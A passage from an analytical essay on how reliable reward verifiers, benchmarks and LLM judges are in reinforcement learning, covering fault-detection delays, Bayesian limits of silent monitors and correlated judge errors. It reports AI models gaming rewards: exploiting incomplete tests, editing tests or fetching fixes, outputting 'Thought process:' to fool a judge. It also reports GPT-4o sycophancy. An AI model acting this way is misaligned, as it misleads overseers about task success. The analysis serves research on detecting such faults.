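Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 1 in 20 and 42%. If 42% of the problems had errors that any reviewer would recognise, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem only about three times in 10,000. The problems in the early subsample may have been better than those added later, or the later review may have counted smaller defects. If neither is true, the second reviewers missed most of the faulty problems, recognising roughly one in eight. That would not be surprising for problems whose solutions take days to reconstruct.

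The corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Most of the errors that affected scores were therefore probably false rejections. They would have made little difference to someone using the benchmark only to choose the best model.

Making problems public did not ensure that people checked them either. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader pointed out that the first public example problem, one of the benchmark's most visible, made no sense as stated. Apparently nobody had told the authors before. The problem's author confirmed that one formula was nonsense but thought it too strong to say the same of the whole problem.

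### The delays compared

For the audits and the exposed chains of thought, the table uses the publication date as the date of notice, so someone may have known about the errors earlier.

| Case | In effect from | Noticed, and how | Cause found | Response | Delay before notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward sign | Start of the affected run | After the run, from explicit outputs | No date given | No date given | One run |
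| GPT-4o sycophancy | Training, date unknown; release began 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025, from early use and feedback | Early assessment by 2 May 2025 | New system prompt 27 April; rollback from 28 April | 3 days after release |
| Goblins | GPT-5.1 or earlier | November 2025, after user complaints | After GPT-5.4, by 29 April 2026 | Personality retired mid-March 2026; reward removed | Unknown; 3 to 6 more months to find the cause |
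| Chains of thought exposed at Anthropic | Before February 2026 | By 7 April 2026, method not given | By 7 April 2026 | Not described | Unknown; three models affected |
| Chains of thought exposed at OpenAI | Unknown | By 8 May 2026, by automated scan | By 8 May 2026 | Detector for exposed reasoning | Unknown |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | By 23 February 2026, after scores slowed | Same audit | OpenAI stopped reporting scores | Up to 18 months |
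| SWE-bench Pro | At least 8 months before the audit | Later in 2026, by audit | Same audit | Recommendation withdrawn | 8 months or more |
| FrontierMath | February and June 2025 | By 11 May 2026, by AI-assisted review | Same review | Corrected version 12 June 2026 | 10 to 14 months for most errors |

The delays vary widely, even among similar faults. The reversed sign and the exposed chains of thought were both bugs in training code, but the first lasted for a single run and the second affected at least three models. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy caused by user ratings within three days, while the goblins went months without a serious investigation. People found problems fastest when the bad behaviour was obvious in individual replies, and more slowly when each output or score looked normal on its own.

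The time between noticing an error and finding its cause shows more of a pattern. A scan that finds reasoning text in a grader's input has more or less found the fault already. In the goblin case, staff knew about the symptom long before they knew which reward was responsible. This fits the view that faults in code are easier to trace, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI did not treat the goblins as urgent at first.

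The table leaves out errors that nobody has found. Suppose half of all errors are found after a month and half after three years. Of the errors that began in the past two years, only the first group could appear in the table, so the typical delay would seem to be a month. Very short errors are also missing, because people seldom publish reports about a parser that crashes on the first day of a run and is working again within hours. The cases therefore show that some serious faults in code were silent, but they can't show whether programs usually fail loudly.

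Developers also choose what to publish, and most of these cases come from OpenAI. A company that builds a detector and reports what it finds will look worse in such a table than one that never scans its old runs.

Public use probably shortened several of the delays, because many people read ChatGPT's replies and outside researchers can examine a benchmark's public problems. Only the developer's staff and any monitors they build can check a private training reward. Users could not have seen what Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders were reading, and no one outside the companies can say how long those two faults lasted.

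## How far to trust a verifier that raises no alarm, or several that agree

When a verifier raises no alarm, it may be working well, or it may have a fault that gives no sign. The lack of an alarm is stronger evidence that the verifier works when a fault would have been more likely to trigger one.

### What silence is worth

Let $\pi$ be the chance, before training starts, that a verifier has a serious error, and $d$ the chance that such an error would raise an alarm. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

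$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 20%. If serious errors raise an alarm 90% of the time, the chance of a serious error when there is no alarm is 2.4%. If they raise an alarm only 20% of the time, that chance is 16.7%. If $\pi$ were 50%, the two chances would be 9.1% and 44.4%.

The value of $d$ differs between kinds of error, so an engineer should do the calculation separately for each. If a crash would be noticed 99% of the time, a month without one cuts a 20% chance of a crashing fault to 0.2%. If a false acceptance would be noticed only 5% of the time, a month without a reported one cuts the same 20% chance to just 19.2%. Silence from a deterministic checker is therefore strong evidence against crashing faults but weak evidence against false acceptances. False rejections fall in between, because reading a few rejected answers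 often exposes them. If the surrounding code catches exceptions and returns 0, silence is weak evidence against crashes too.

Waiting longer helps less than it seems to. If a faulty verifier had a fresh 20% chance of raising an alarm each week, ten silent weeks would lower the probability that it is faulty from 20% to 2.6%. But if the fault is that it accepts off-by-one errors, and nobody could see this in the first week, it is just as hard to see in the tenth.

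False alarms make silence weaker evidence. If a monitor raises an alarm at rate $d$ when there is an error and at rate $f$ when there is none, its silence multiplies the odds of an error by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. The proof by Moya and colleagues means that, for false acceptances, $d$ equals $f$ in any monitor that sees only the training record, so a 20% chance of a false acceptance is still 20% after the monitor stays silent. They also prove that no correction based on this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers. Audits, in which someone establishes whether an accepted answer is right, do help. In their experiments, a correction that used audits of some answers reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy.

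An audit that finds no wrong answers is also some evidence that the verifier is sound, but how much depends on how well the reader recognises wrong answers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the verifier has a serious error, which would make 5% of its accepted answers wrong. Someone reads 45 accepted answers at random and finds nothing wrong. If the reader would recognise every wrong answer, the audit had a 90% chance of exposing the error, and the chance that the error exists falls to about 2%. If the reader would recognise only one wrong answer in ten, the audit had a 20% chance of exposing it, and the chance that it exists falls only to about 17%.

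### Do rule-based rewards deserve more trust?

DeepSeek has been one of the most influential advocates of rule-based checking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation" and recommends it wherever possible. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that a model-assigned reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. It concedes that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

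DeepSeek's experience supports this comparison between two kinds of reward in mathematics and contest programming, but supports it less well in software engineering. DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because the evaluations took too long, so it had seen less of the harnesses in which agents edit tests or download the fix.

Srivastava and Aggarwal go further in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" because it uses only tasks where a program can establish the truth. They write, "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker."

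That sentence is nearly true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A policy can exploit incomplete tests or a mistranslated formal statement even when the compiler or proof checker works correctly, as models did with a working logic checker in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). Gupta and Joshi object that developers often treat the reward from such a checker as exact when it is still a proxy for the task. They note that the PRIME paper even describes exact matching as unhackable.

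Defenders of RLVR can reply that many false acceptances do little damage. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, RLVR is robust to false acceptances and any hacking comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. In the paper's experiments, models hacked more when the same shortcut worked across more prompts, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. If this holds more widely, a gap in one task's tests is less dangerous than a gap in a matching rule that scores every question.

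Being able to read a checker's code can also lead people to trust it too much, because reading a rule mainly shows them what it does with the inputs they think of. The tolerance behind the off-by-one error was visible in the checker's rule, but it looks harmless until someone considers large whole numbers. If an engineer runs fewer tests because the code is readable, an alarm becomes less likely.

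### Do developers watch learned rewards more closely?

There is little evidence of how much attention developers usually give to each kind of verifier, only individual examples. DeepSeek limited preference rewards in R1's training, which shows that it was wary of them. Other developers have used learned models to catch failures of deterministic checkers. OpenAI described a GPT-4o monitor that looked for exploits of test harnesses, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) cites developers who added a learned reward model or an LLM judge to rule-based rewards to check that a response fulfilled the instruction.

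The answer would affect how to interpret the record of known failures. Suppose programs and learned rewards each have a 20% chance of a serious error, but developers notice 80% of the errors in learned rewards and only 20% of those in programs. They would then report four times as many failures of learned rewards, although both fail equally often. A learned reward that had raised no alarm would also be safer than a program that had raised none, with a 4.8% chance of a serious error against 16.7%.

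### When two verifiers agree

A second verifier is an obvious way to catch what the first one misses. Suppose one verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and another accepts 10%. The share that both accept is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = a_1a_2 + \rho\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and both verifiers accept 0.5% of wrong answers. At a correlation of 0.3 they both accept about 2.5%, five times as many. At about 0.69 the figure reaches 5%, so the second verifier accepts everything that the first wrongly accepts and adds no protection.

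On hard questions, correlation between the verifiers' errors makes a large difference. When only one of 16 answers is right and both verifiers accept that answer, using the stricter verifier alone gives 43% of rewards to wrong answers. Requiring both to accept cuts this to 7% if their errors are independent, but only to 27% if the correlation is 0.3.

Requiring agreement also has a cost, because each verifier rejects some right answers. If they reject 10% and 15% independently, the pair rejects 23.5%.

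### Nine judges and two effective votes

Correlations well above 0.3 are common among LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each judge got wrong, measured the correlation between the errors of every pair, and calculated the panel's effective votes:

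$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the panel's average error varies as much as that of about two independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

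Kohli simulated majority-vote accuracy separately because the formula doesn't predict it. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, about 0.02% would be expected to be wrong.

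Ambiguous sentences can't explain most of the result, although some of these errors may be reasonable readings of such sentences, since the answer key is only a majority opinion. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a vote.

Choosing judges from different companies barely lowered the correlation between them, which averaged about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for those from different ones. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

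Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern with newer models that chose the better of two replies.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
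| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| Those six and the five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes seem to fall on the same items.

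When a frontier model was paired with a small open-weight model, their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because two judges with very different error rates can't have perfectly correlated errors. But at these judges' average error rates of 11% and 34%, the correlation could have been as high as 0.49, so unlike judges did share fewer errors.

More independence didn't always produce better verdicts. Adding the five open-weight models raised the six frontier models' majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without them. A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

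### One verifier and eight answers

Errors can also cluster when a single verifier scores several answers to the same question. If they do, GRPO's averaging over a group dampens individual errors less than people often assume. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 groups of eight answers to maths problems by a small Qwen model. The correlation between rule-based verifier errors within a group was 0.53. By the formula Kohli used, eight answers then carry as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

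The clustering depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was about zero for answers with units written as text, 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This pattern is plausible because if a question's answer is a square root, all eight attempts run into the same weakness in the parser, whereas a stray space may appear in only one.

Gupta and Joshi point out, and Xin acknowledges, that differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the 0.53 correlation. For example, suppose the verifier never errs on half the questions and errs independently on 40% of answers to each of the rest. Pooling all the questions gives a correlation of 0.25 from the difference in difficulty alone. Xin also calculated the correlation from rule verdicts and answer keys, without human labels, so some of the clustering may come from the policy's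 own mistakes.

Even so, the clustering makes audits less informative. If the 0.53 figure is right, reading 48 answers from six questions gives about as much information as ten independent checks. Reading one answer from each of 48 questions avoids the problem. The effect on training may be milder, because wrongly rejecting a whole group leaves every advantage at zero.

Xin argues that adding verifiers does not address this clustering at all. That seems too strong. Adding another verifier with the same weak parser would achieve little, but one that handles square roots correctly could fix the whole group's scores.

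### Independent programs and ensembles of reward models

Engineers ran into this problem in ordinary software long before LLM judges existed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. They ran each program on a million test inputs. Most programs rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

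Rule-based answer checkers also agree closely. Xin scored the same groups with four sets of rules, ranging from exact string matching to flexible numerical comparison. For any two sets, at most 0.83% of groups contained an answer whose advantage was positive under one and negative under the other. The rules still made many mistakes. On 5,556 human-labelled answers, chosen to include disputed cases, exact matching was right 75.9% of the time and a looser string match 89.5%.

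Researchers have tried to make learned rewards safer by combining several reward models into an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation compared with single reward models. Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds, the random starting points for training the base model, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the later finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because every member shared some errors and a policy could exploit them without causing any disagreement.

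Pretraining several base models is expensive, so much of the later work has been on cheaper ensembles. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some developers put several small scoring layers on one shared network, while others give each ensemble member its own set of small weight adjustments, known as LoRA. In a comparison of the two, LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking. Other approaches average the weights of several reward models, or route each input to specialised parts of one model. The cheaper designs save money by sharing more of the network, so their members probably also make more of the same errors.

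### Pairing a program with a learned model

A program and a learned model might err more independently than two programs or two learned models, because they reach their verdicts so differently. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The closest evidence is in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, where Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) scored 750 responses to 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

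| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Better rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The better rule-based checker erred only by rejecting right answers, and the reward model with a low threshold erred mostly by accepting wrong ones. The two therefore never accepted the same wrong answer here. Reward models don't always err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In the tests described earlier, AceMath-7B-RM accepted few wrong answers and rejected many right ones.

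When two verifiers disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement can expose a silent error without an oracle. The percentages in the table imply that the reward model accepted about 260 to 290 responses that the better checker rejected. Between 35% and 42% of these were correct answers that the checker had missed, and the rest were wrong answers that the reward model had let through. An engineer who read a handful of them would probably find weaknesses in both verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which answers that verifiers disagreed about were mostly wrong, which suggests that the judges were too lenient.

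The same comparison would have exposed the judge that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer. An answer matcher would have found no answer in those responses, so the two verifiers would have disagreed about nearly every output by the time the policy collapsed. A judge might also detect the error when a matcher accepts 10,001 as equal to 10,000.

Xin's labelled answers also suggest that programs and learned models have different strengths. On small numbers, rules with a numerical tolerance were right 99.2% of the time, and CompassVerifier-3B, a language model trained to check answers, was right 97.9% of the time. On answers ending in a full stop, CompassVerifier was right 86.7% of the time, and the best set of rules 83.8%. These comparisons are rough because CompassVerifier scored only some of the answers, with priority given to disputed ones.

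A verifier that runs as code is not necessarily independent of a learned one. If a language model writes a test suite and overlooks an unusual input, the tests will not cover that input, and an LLM judge reading the patch may overlook it too.

Two verifiers whose errors are independent when measured before training may not stay that way. If the reward requires both to accept, training can make answers that fool both more common, even if they start as only 0.5% of wrong answers. An engineer can avoid this by keeping one verifier out of the reward and using it only to flag disagreements.

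### Using a rule to limit a reward model

Tao and colleagues put both verifiers into the reward. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses a rule to sort the answers to each question into accepted and rejected, then ranks the answers within each set by a reward model's scores. It rescales the scores so that

$$\hat r \in \begin{cases} [-\alpha,\ \alpha] & \text{if the rule rejects the answer,} \\ [1-\beta,\ 1+\beta] & \text{if the rule accepts it.} \end{cases}$$

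If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, a rejected answer scores at most 0.05 and an accepted one at least 0.95. A rejected answer therefore always scores below an accepted one, however highly the reward model rates it. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time and compared HERO with each verifier alone. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% and 47.1%, respectively.

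| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Rule | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |

HERO did best in every comparison, but its advantage was much smaller when the training answers were hard to check. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the rule accepting so few of them. Training on these problems with the rule alone slightly lowered the model's score on the easy-to-check tests. The software would not have raised an exception to flag that drop, although an engineer might have noticed how many questions received only zeros.

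Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the rejected answers. On the hard-to-check tests, accuracy was 62.2% without ranking, 65.2% when only accepted answers were ranked, 68.4% when only rejected answers were ranked, and 73.2% when both were. These figures appear to come from a single test set. The larger gain from ranking rejected answers makes sense if the rule rejects many right answers, because the reward model can rank some of them above the wrong ones.

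The rule offers no protection when it rejects every answer to a question, because the reward model's scores alone then determine which answers the update favours. If the update also divides by the group's standard deviation, as in the GRPO formula given earlier, even tiny differences in score produce advantages as large as big differences would. A policy could then learn to use an empty phrase that raises its reward-model score, starting with the hardest questions. HERO's test results show no sign of this, but the training sets were small, and a longer run would give the policy more chances to find such a phrase.

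HERO's success also doesn't show that the rule and the reward model err independently. The improvement could come simply from the reward model giving the policy something to learn from when the rule scores every answer the same. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could replace the reward model with one whose errors are known to overlap less with the rule's and see whether the policy improves further.
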